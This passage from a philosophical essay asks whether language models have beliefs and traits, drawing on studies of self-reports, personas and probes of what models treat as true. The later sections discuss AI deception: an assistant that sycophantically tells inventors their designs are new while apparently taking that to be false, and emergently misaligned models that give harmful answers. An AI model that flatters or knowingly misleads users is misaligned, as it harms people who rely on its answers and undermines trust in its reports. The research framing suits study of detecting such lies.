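The correlations also need care because, in every task except the card game, the results fell into two clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the policies. The researchers checked whether models whose stated intention changed more between the two policies also changed their behavior more. The two changes were correlated for the card game (*r* = 0.46) but not for sycophancy (*r* = −0.02). The card game therefore has the best evidence that a stronger intention goes with a larger change in behavior, although its correlation was the weakest of the three in the main analysis. This check doesn't work for honesty, because its two policies, matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable, are not opposites. The researchers provisionally call honesty their clearest case of a shared cause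 in training.

The negative link for implicit bias may have a simple explanation. The models' associations were almost the same in every conversation, and the researchers scored them against two policies, sorting without bias and sorting fast by intuition. A model that always produces stereotyped associations will fit the second policy better. If it has also learned to express disapproval of bias, it will endorse the first more strongly, which produces a negative correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing it more, but the correlation could arise without the models trying to suppress anything.

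The researchers also had the models play 30 characters, which made the self-reports more consistent. The correlation between a model's openness scores in different conversations was almost zero under the ordinary settings (*r* = 0.01) but 0.61 when it played a character. But across conversations, the link between self-reports and behavior rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty, and none of the nine models without a reliable positive link gained one. Weckauff and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on insecure code, which described themselves as well behaved and still gave harmful answers.

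The comparison may have favored the intention items, which named the same policy the researchers used to score behavior, while the Big Five items named no task. Kocielnik and colleagues did this on purpose, because they wanted to know whether a more specific measure predicts better. But they also mostly compared runs of the same model, which is a little like asking whether Clara helps more on the days when she rates herself as more helpful. A trait is supposed to stay the same from one run to the next, so this may also have put the Big Five at a disadvantage.

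Traits should be better at telling different models apart, and the Big Five showed some promise there. Models with higher self-rated neuroticism turned over fewer cards on average. This is weak evidence because there were only 11 models, and one trait was clearly related to implicit bias in the opposite direction from the one expected. The runs with characters are a better test because the 30 characters differ in personality, and the Big Five again predicted almost nothing in them.

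### Agreeing with opposite statements

Perhaps the questionnaires don't measure a model's traits in the first place. A person who agrees with "I worry about things" usually disagrees with "I keep my cool". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, and those that agreed more with statements of the first kind also tended to agree more with the second. They describe an answer with this equation:

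*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is respondent *i*'s answer to item *j*, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ*ᵢ is the trait, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is noise. The sign *k*ⱼ is +1 for items like "I worry about things" and −1 for items like "I keep my cool". The bias *b*ᵢ is the respondent's tendency to answer toward the high or low end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

Suppose a nervous person rates two statements on a scale from 1 to 5, giving "I worry about things" a 4 and "I keep my cool" a 2. Half the difference between the answers is 1, so the person's trait score is one point above the midpoint. The average answer is 3, which is the midpoint, so there is no bias. A model that gives both statements a 4 has a trait score at the midpoint and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had contained only statements like "I worry about things", the model would have looked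 as nervous as the person.

Bias accounted for between 81% and 90% of the differences among models, compared with 9% to 16% among people. Tests of behavior had the same weakness. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B appears to seek risk. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, models seemed very consistent when bias and trait pointed the same way, but this consistency disappeared when the items were balanced (*r* = −0.95 between balance and consistency).

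Half of the 56 models were small, with no more than 7.5 billion parameters, and the ten commercial models showed about half as much bias as the others. But even leading models such as GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles depending on which items the researchers used. Meyer and colleagues tested each model in its default state and warn against concluding that models have no lasting tendencies.

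Questionnaires can detect a personality that someone has just described to a model, even if they reveal little about the model by itself. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned character accounted for 92% of the variation in models' self-reports and about 90% of the variation in observers' reports on them.

Another problem is that it is easy to tell what personality items measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' questionnaire answers with how they respond to ordinary requests. The study used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had said how closely such replies resembled their own thinking, which linked many of the replies to particular traits and values. The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to write each reply.

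A model's traits ranked similarly on two questionnaires about the same traits, with an average correlation of 0.77. The questionnaire rankings matched rankings based on the model's replies much less closely, with correlations of 0.26 for the longer questionnaire and 0.11 for the shorter one. With only five traits to rank, the result for any one model is very uncertain. Among the people in the earlier research, questionnaire answers did help to predict which replies they would identify with. When Song and colleagues reworded the questionnaire items to make it harder to tell what they measured, the models' answers became less consistent. The models may therefore have recognized the trait being measured in the original items and given the answer that sounds good.

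Language models' self-reports can be a poor guide to their behavior even when the questions are about things chatbots do, rather than parties and worrying. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviors such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, then had 151 people rate replies from the same models. Their ratings agreed fairly well with those of language models used as judges (*r* = 0.51), but hardly at all with the models' self-reports (*r* = 0.09). The raters agreed most about how guarded a model was, but the self-reports didn't predict those ratings. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was slightly less guarded than average, while the raters found it much more guarded.

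This is the best evidence here that models have traits observers can see. It also suggests that the Big Five's failure in Kocielnik's experiments reflects the limits of self-reports more than a lack of traits. But Contreras asked raters to judge replies they had already read, not to forecast what a model would write next.

### Advice that depends on the scenario

Psychologists who distrust self-reports often use situational judgment tests, which describe a realistic situation and ask what to do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into 2,262 requests for advice and gave them to 25 models. The models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. Many models endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended acting on impulse.

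The models also tended to agree with one another. Even where people were evenly split between two actions, about 83% of models from ten families recommended the same one. An observer who knows only that a system is a chatbot could therefore predict its advice most of the time from what other chatbots recommend. This fits pluralism, because the prediction requires no knowledge of the model's individual traits or beliefs. The agreement also leaves little for a trait measure to explain on such questions.

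*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models playing police officers, mostly using a small version of Google's Gemma. Each scenario had six responses, one for each of six personality traits. Trait scores based on these choices predicted results on other tests better than questionnaire scores did. For example, the correlation between agreeableness and results on a test of emotional understanding was 0.70 using the choice-based scores and 0.51 using the questionnaire scores.

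The scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variation in the choices, and the average effect of the persona accounted for only 3.8%. The remaining 57.3% can't be mostly chance, because the model gave nearly the same answers when retested. Much of it probably comes from the persona's effect varying between scenarios.

Such a pattern can be completely regular and still leave no trace in the averages. Suppose Officer Adams is gentle with teenagers and strict with drivers, while Officer Brown is strict with teenagers and gentle with drivers. Both officers are gentle half the time, and so both teenagers and drivers meet a gentle officer half the time. Knowing only the officer or only the situation doesn't help us predict anything, but someone who knows both will always be right. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) starts from an equation that splits behavior into a stable level, a response to the situation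 and noise:

*Y* = *τ* + *s*(*X*) + *ε*

It then adds a term to the response *s*(*X*) to represent how a particular person reacts in a particular context. This term distinguishes Adams from Brown.

How outgoing or anxious people act often varies more between occasions than between individuals. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that models with personas don't capture this variation. Yost found, however, that a persona's choices do vary with the scenario, so the models may vary in ways that people don't. Either way, a user who wants to predict a persona should probably learn how it behaves in the kind of situation that matters to her, as Harman and Doris would advise about people. Some tendencies may still be broader. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) strengthened or weakened trait-like features inside one model, and its choices shifted in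 the expected direction across many situations.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well beliefs predict what models do, without asking the models to describe themselves. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and decides about screening for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher.

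Each case came with 16 prompts, three for a probability, such as the probability that the patient has kidney disease, and 13 for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, if you maximize your expected score, deciding whether a patient's risk meets a 10% threshold for screening is equivalent to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins nine points if she is ill and loses one if she isn't.

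Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient has kidney disease. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the chance of a yes is given by

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Because *β*ⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Together *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ fix the tipping point, the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely, and a larger *β*ⱼ makes the switch from no to yes sharper. The researchers anchor *z* by assuming that when a model states a probability, it states *z* on average. They also assume that once we know *z*, none of the answers tells us anything more about the others.

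Suppose that *z* is 0.2 for a patient, *β* is 3, and the model's tipping points are exactly those in its instructions. The formula then gives a 92% chance that the model will screen her if it is instructed to screen at a risk of 10% or more, and an 11% chance if the threshold is 33.3%.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's three judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the forecast correctly ranks two patients whom the model treated differently. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, a single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers together. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

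The predictions for capable models also held up when the researchers fitted the formula to two domains and applied it to the third, or fitted it to two ways of posing a decision and applied it to another. Weaker models were more easily swayed by wording, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

"Belief" here means a number that makes a system's answers predictable in a sensible way. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether anything inside the network should be called a belief. They say a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, they construe the model of belief like the driver at the junction, who only needs to know where the other car will go.

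A model that screens almost everyone has a low tipping point, and we might well call it cautious. The formula combines this tendency, which stays the same for all patients, with the model's belief about each one. We need both to predict whether the model will screen a particular patient, because its belief about that patient has to be strong enough to reach the tipping point. The study hardly tests whether observers can work out what a model wants, since the prompts usually state the goal.

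A pluralist might reply that we don't need the belief, because the facts of the case are enough to predict the decision. Someone who has noticed that chatbots recommend screening for older patients with diabetes can predict the next recommendation without attributing a belief. Smolin and Wilder didn't compare their forecasts with forecasts of this kind, but one of their experiments suggests that the facts are not enough. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which reasoning came before, though the facts were always the same. Knowing what the model had said after the same reasoning generally helped to predict its next decision.

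The reasoning is text in the conversation, as the questionnaire was in Kocielnik's experiments. In those experiments, the questionnaire's influence on the next answer was a reason to distrust the self-report. Here the researchers treat the reasoning's influence as a way one run of a model comes to believe something that another run doesn't. Both descriptions are reasonable, and both imply that anyone predicting a model's answers should look at what it has just read or written.

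### A contest in which observers make the forecasts

None of these experiments shows which kind of description would best help an observer. John predicts what Betty will do at the light without giving her a questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues compared broad traits with specific intentions, and specific measures predict better in people too. A narrow trait, such as turning over few cards in games of this kind, might have predicted as well as the intention. Smolin and Wilder measured no traits, and each of their tasks depends on a single yes-or-no fact.

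A fairer experiment would have observers forecast the same behavior from different descriptions of the same model. Suppose a company uses a language model to check expense claims. A team reads 50 of its decisions and writes four descriptions of about the same length:

- **Trait.** It is lenient and gives in when people object.
- **Role.** It checks claims for the finance department, whose rules require a receipt for every expense.
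- **Past behavior.** It approved 41 of the 50 claims, including six of the eight where the employee argued with it.
- **Belief and desire.** It thinks that taxi rides under $20 need no receipt, and it wants to settle each claim in one exchange.

Other people would each read one description and say how likely the model is to approve each of a set of new claims, which the team had never seen. Such forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. Someone who says 0.8 for a claim that the model approves scores 0.04, and lower is better. Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25. But if the model also approves 82% of the new claims, someone who knows only that rate can say 0.82 every time and score about 0.15, so a description is useful only if its readers score lower than that.

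The descriptions would have to lead to different forecasts for the new claims. Every group will expect a routine claim with a receipt to be approved. If an employee without a receipt keeps insisting, the trait is more helpful than the role. If the company changed its rules yesterday and nobody told the model, the model's beliefs matter most, as Nina's did when her meeting moved to another floor. If the company moves the model to screening job applications, its record with taxi receipts won't help much, but its leniency might carry over. The researchers should test several models in new conversations and write a broad and a specific version of each description, so that no kind of description wins just by being more detailed.

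Belief descriptions are the hardest to test fairly. A trait or a role is the same for every claim, but a belief description depends on the claim and on the text the model has processed. If only the belief group learns that the model was not given the new rules, that group will predict better because it has more information. The other groups need the same fact in words that don't mention belief, such as "the new rules are not in its instructions". The researchers could then see whether describing the model as believing something helps observers use that fact.

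The contest would show which descriptions are useful, but not which ones people would normally use. To find that out, the researchers could let observers choose which descriptions to read and charge them a little for each. Fiebich and Coltheart would expect observers to read only the role or the record for routine claims, and to pay to read about the model's beliefs when a claim looks odd or a lot of money is at stake. Westra would expect observers to use traits to work out what the model believes and wants. If so, observers who already know its beliefs and desires should seldom pay to read about its traits.

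## How much would be lost if there were no beliefs

If observers could predict what a company's expense checker would do well enough from its role and its record, they could stop asking what it believes, and little would be lost. The philosophers who argued about eliminating beliefs thought the loss would be far greater.

Churchland expected people to gain from replacing talk of beliefs and desires with a better theory of the brain. Near the end of his 1981 paper, he imagined three ways this might happen. In the most modest, people learn the vocabulary of a finished neuroscience and describe themselves and each other in it. In another, they use their knowledge of the brain to build a new language, more powerful than any natural one, and teach it to their children. In the boldest, devices connect people's brains directly, much as a bundle of nerve fibers connects the two halves of one brain.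 People would then understand each other without sentences, and libraries would hold recordings of neural activity instead of books.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". He thought that nothing else predicts people nearly as well. Suppose a stranger phones from Arizona and invites Fodor to lecture there on Tuesday, and Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight. The stranger can then predict, days ahead and from across the country, which airport Fodor will walk out of.

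Pluralists can explain the stranger's success without appealing to beliefs. In Andrews's example, a teacher expected a student at three o'clock because he had said he would come, and people generally do what they say they will do.

### The deflationary argument

This answer suggests that both philosophers exaggerated. The argument has four steps:

1. People make most of their everyday predictions from habits, traits, norms, roles and situations, without attributing beliefs.
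2. They can also explain what AI systems do by persona, habit or role.
3. If there are no beliefs, people lose only the predictions and explanations that attribute them.
4. So the loss would be smaller than Fodor feared, and the change smaller than Churchland hoped.

Nobody has counted how often people use each method of prediction, so "most" in the first step is a guess, though a reasonable one for routine life. The second step is true of some behavior. But a single degree of belief also predicted the decisions of capable models well, and nobody has yet compared it with the alternatives.

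Even an exact count of how often people attribute beliefs would be a poor measure of what would be lost if there were no beliefs. A family may use a fire extinguisher once in twenty years, but that one use justifies owning it. If people rarely attribute beliefs, but do so when a friend is about to make a serious mistake, the loss could still be large.

### If beliefs had never existed

The argument starts from how people predict behavior and concludes with what would happen if beliefs didn't exist. These are separate matters, as in the case of John and Betty at the red light. A defender of the argument can accept this, because the argument is only about how much would be lost without beliefs, not about whether they exist.

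The third step may overstate the loss. If there are no beliefs now, there never were any, yet the neighbor still correctly predicted that the woman would take her umbrella. The neighbor could keep making predictions the same way, just as engineers could keep using Carnot's result after physicists gave up caloric. But she would have to give up her explanation, since the woman can't have taken the umbrella because of a belief she didn't have.

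Fodor argued that commonsense psychology keeps making successful predictions because beliefs and desires exist. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, considers the same argument for chatbots, since people can often predict what ChatGPT will write by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. Pluralism weakens Fodor's argument, because successfully predicting someone's behavior from a role or habit is no evidence that they have beliefs. Predictions like the one about Nina, whose colleague expects her to go to the wrong floor, are better evidence of beliefs.

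### Giving the beliefs to a character

Explaining a chatbot by its persona may still involve beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define personas as stable patterns of dispositions that we can interpret as characters with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. If they are right, someone who explains an answer by the persona is still attributing beliefs, but to the persona. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, a paper from October 2026, supports this. In its experiments, a model learned to react as someone with a particular core belief would, and the training affected far more than how it reacted.

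A defender can reply that many explanations by persona don't use the character's beliefs. "Calm" and "methodical" describe a manner, and an explanation by habit or role doesn't need a character. This reply works for the assistant that answers "No" to simple sums, but not for the expense checker that approves a taxi ride because it believes the old rules still apply.

It is hard to say what has that belief, if anything does. The model is the obvious candidate, but the same model behaves very differently across a huge number of conversations. The table lists the main proposals Beckmann and Butlin discuss, with a difficulty for each.

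| What might hold the belief | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| The model, meaning the trained network in general | It behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs |
| The hardware that runs it | One conversation can move between data centers, and one machine handles many conversations |
| The virtual instance, meaning the model at work in one conversation | Its character can change completely halfway through |
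| The thread, meaning a conversation and every model that takes part in it | A new model replaces the old model's internal states with its own |
| The instance-persona, meaning the part of a conversation in which one persona is active | A new persona starts out with access to its predecessor's states |
| The model-persona, meaning the mechanisms behind one persona in all of a model's conversations | It may have heard about a new rule in one conversation and not in another |

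In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favors the view that we are talking to the thread. Jonathan Birch thinks nothing persists through a conversation except the transcript and the network's similarity to itself, so he considers the character we seem to be talking to an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin tested whether anything besides the transcript makes a persona persist. As a model processes a text, it stores numbers for each word and uses them when it writes later words. They took a conversation that had led a model called Qwen to talk as if it were conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored numbers for its earlier replies by about 15% toward the usual Assistant persona, without changing the words of the conversation. After that, it called itself a "language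 model" all ten times. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a persona depends partly on internal states that last from one reply to the next.

We can't tell from these states whether a new persona is a new individual. After an iron rod passed through the brain of the railroad worker Phineas Gage, his friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think that one person lived through the change. A chatbot whose persona changes also keeps access to what came before, which is a reason to count the virtual instance as the individual. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the virtual instance and the two kinds of persona are all serious candidates.

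We could treat the beliefs as fiction, and then we wouldn't need to find an owner for them. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views. Realists hold that the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that it generates a fictional character. The paper defends fictionalism. According to a summary in Neuroscience News, the philosopher Tom Roberts similarly describes talking to a chatbot as a live, make-believe dialogue with such a character. A reader can predict that Sherlock Holmes will examine the window because he suspects a burglar, even though Holmes doesn't exist. Fictionalists can predict a chatbot in the same way, by attributing beliefs to its character.

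Characters in fiction usually depend on someone with a mind. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Shevlin discusses two people, Roberta and Callum, who play characters in a game, with Roberta as a queen. While the game goes well, we can predict what happens by attributing mental states to the characters. If Roberta makes the queen do something absurd and Callum stops the game to complain, we have to consider the players. Shevlin therefore asks what plays Roberta's part in a chatbot. One answer is that nothing does. The Surrealists played a game in which each player added to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result often made sense though nobody had planned it. Perhaps a network combines fragments of human writing in a similar way. Shevlin thinks this account fits base models better than today's assistants,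 which keep up one character while they search the web, take in new information and work with others.

A fictionalist can answer that the network does what an author does without having a mind, and that interpretability research will show how. That may be right, but then the character's beliefs are a placeholder for an explanation we don't yet have. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, also object that it is unclear what roleplay views predict, and so how to test them against views that attribute mental states to models. Fictionalists still have to say which replies belong to the same character, as Beckmann and Butlin point out.

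Fictionalism also can't rescue the deflationary argument if *nobody* has beliefs. Users who make believe that a chatbot is worried are imagining that it is worried, and imagining is a propositional attitude too. So users can treat a chatbot's mind as fiction only if they have propositional attitudes, which Churchland denies.

### Whether the assistant lied

We could predict everything an assistant will say and still not know whether it is lying. Suppose Ines has spent a year designing a bicycle lock and asks an assistant whether her design is new. It says yes, although a company patented the same design in 1998. Anyone who knew that the assistant is sycophantic could have predicted its answer, but whether it lied depends on what it believed about the design.

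| What the assistant took to be true | What its answer was | What might prevent another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lock is new | A mistake | Access to patent records |
| Someone has patented the lock | A lie, if it meant to mislead her | Training it to give bad news |
| It had no view either way | A guess presented as a fact | Training it to admit that it doesn't know |

Suppose two assistants each tell the same 100 hopeful inventors that their inventions are new, and 60 of the inventions aren't. Anyone who has seen only these conversations would call both sycophantic. Researchers then describe the same inventions to each assistant without mentioning an inventor and ask how likely each invention is to be new. One assistant gives most of the 60 a low probability, and the other gives them all a high one. Only the first seems to have told people things it took to be false.

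A pluralist could describe the first assistant without mentioning beliefs, as telling inventors one thing and everyone else another. But this description doesn't show which answer was the lie, since the assistant might have misled the researchers rather than the inventors. We could find out by checking which answer guides its other decisions, such as whether it advises an investor to buy the rights. This is close to how Smolin and Wilder infer a degree of belief from many different answers. They point out that deception means *knowingly* misleading someone, so a test for deception presupposes that we can find out what a model believes.

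Researchers can also look inside the network. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether it was reading a true statement or a false one. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have said that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They also tested models with emergent misalignment, for example on statements that deny historical atrocities. The table shows how far each kind of training moved relevant false statements toward 1 in Llama 3.3, how often the model defended a false claim when challenged, and how often it used one in its reasoning.

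| Training | Shift toward true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A description of the character's outlook, plus self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad examples that cause emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model can talk like Darwin while its internal states still mark the existence of the aether as false. It isn't lying if the user asked it to talk like Darwin, but it might be if she thinks she is getting modern physics. Emergent misalignment changes more than what a model says, which makes it harder to call the model's false statements lies. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the classifier may detect something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in a text.

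What a model treats as true can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave a model the script of a conversation in which a chatbot ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the model's activations represented false answers about that topic as factual and true ones as false, while those for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. An investigator who wants to know whether the assistant lied to Ines therefore has to find out what the assistant treated as true at that point in the conversation.

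Knowledge, responsibility and trust also require content. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models lack the intentions that would give their words meaning, but that people can still gain knowledge from them. If so, Ines could learn from an assistant that knows nothing, as she learns the temperature from a thermometer. But on most accounts, she would have to believe what she learned in order to know it.

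Responsibility often depends on belief as well. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because someone switched the labels has made an innocent mistake, but she may have committed a crime if she knew what was in the bottle. Her role and the patient's injury are the same in both cases. Courts can sometimes ignore what people believed. For example, a driver usually has to pay a speeding fine even if he thought he was under the limit. But if courts ignored belief in every case of injury or death, they would punish the nurse equally whether or not she knew she was giving the wrong drug.

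People who say that an assistant lied may assume too much about it. Rathkopf (2026), in *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?*, argues that some psychological descriptions of language models can be literally true and still mislead, because the words suggest a stable agent whom we can hold to account. Ines can't usefully sue the assistant, though she may have a case against the company. But to fix the assistant, the company still needs to know what the assistant took to be true.

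Trust may require less than blame. Ines can rely on an assistant whose answers have usually been right. But to rely on it where she can't check its answers, she also needs to know whether it will tell her when it takes her to be wrong. Calling the assistant a fictional character doesn't remove her need for caution. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) makes a similar point about the emotional dependence that critics of companion chatbots worry about.

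### Beliefs that resemble traits

A folk psychology that drops beliefs but keeps traits may still include beliefs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2002 that to believe something is to have, to a sufficient degree, the dispositions we associate with believing it. Someone who believes it is going to rain tends to say so, takes an umbrella, puts off washing the car and would feel surprised by a clear afternoon. On this account, having a belief is much like having a trait, and a person can have only some of the dispositions. A woman who goes to anti-racist rallies but discriminates without knowing it is somewhere between believing in racial equality and not believing in it.

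Beliefs are much harder to eliminate if they are patterns of dispositions. Ramsey and colleagues' networks stored no sentence separately, but a system can have a pattern of dispositions however it stores information. Churchland could reply, much as he did to functionalists, that this keeps only the word "belief". That reply has some force against anyone who says the pattern causes the behavior, but less against someone who wants to know whether the assistant lied, because she was looking for that pattern.

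Still, belief differs from the traits on the pluralists' list, such as calmness and caution, because we can't identify a belief without stating what the person takes to be true. Taking an umbrella and leaving the car dirty have little in common, except that both make sense for someone with certain desires if it is going to rain. Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief and desire, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, makes this explicit. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

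If beliefs are patterns of this kind, some AI systems may have them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, according to many theories of belief, language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs and desires. Theories that require a mind to work much like a human mind may rule this out. Schwitzgebel's pattern includes feelings such as surprise, so a system without feelings could match only part of it.

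Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think language models represent the world. In one study they describe, a network that had learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves kept track of the board, and researchers could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But beliefs also have to guide action in a stable way. Coding agents that make a plan, test their work and revise the plan seem to meet this condition. However, users set the agents' goals, the agents usually forget everything between sessions, and small changes in wording can change what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as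 pleasing the user, and lies in some conversations. In that case, its changing answers would be evidence of dishonesty, as with the assistant that flattered inventors.

Shevlin suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone in their family, but often don't draw the obvious conclusions, such as that the real person is missing. Their conviction is like a belief in some ways and like imagining in others. A chatbot's states might combine with one another across many subjects, as beliefs do, but differ from beliefs in how long they last and in whether the chatbot minds being wrong. A chess computer's states are less like beliefs because they concern only chess. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people's habit of attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots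 gives us some reason to accept these attributions, though other evidence could override it.

Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether the system really believes anything. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could then quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to. He adds that we will eventually have to decide what counts as a real belief. Whether a belief is real matters for some moral questions, but Ines would have reason to worry even if the system only quasi-believed that someone had already patented the lock.

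These views create a problem for the deflationary argument. If a belief is only a pattern of dispositions, many chatbots have something close to beliefs, so they are poor examples of how to explain behavior without beliefs. Chatbots may have no beliefs if a belief has to be a separate sentence-like state in the head, but then people may have none either. We would lose little without beliefs of this second kind, because the patterns of dispositions would remain and we could still use them to tell a lie from a mistake.

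### What people could stop saying

People could give up much of what they say about beliefs without missing it. A customer doesn't need to say that the waiter thinks she ordered soup, and a driver doesn't need to say that his car thinks the door is open. Users could also stop saying that a chatbot believes in them. Saying so may make them feel better, but it doesn't help them predict the chatbot's next answer.

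They would find it harder to give up the uses that depend on a difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be. Nina's colleague needs that difference to know whom to call, a teacher needs it to find out why a pupil keeps getting the same sum wrong, and a court needs it to tell the two nurses apart. Anyone who wants to admit a mistake needs it too, since "I thought the meeting was on the second floor" is more informative than "I went to the second floor".

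None of these uses requires the word "belief" or a sentence stored in the brain. Churchland's new language could serve them if its speakers could say what a person had got wrong. A library of neural recordings would need a catalog showing the same thing. Without one, someone who borrowed the nurse's recording could not tell whether the nurse knew what was in the bottle.
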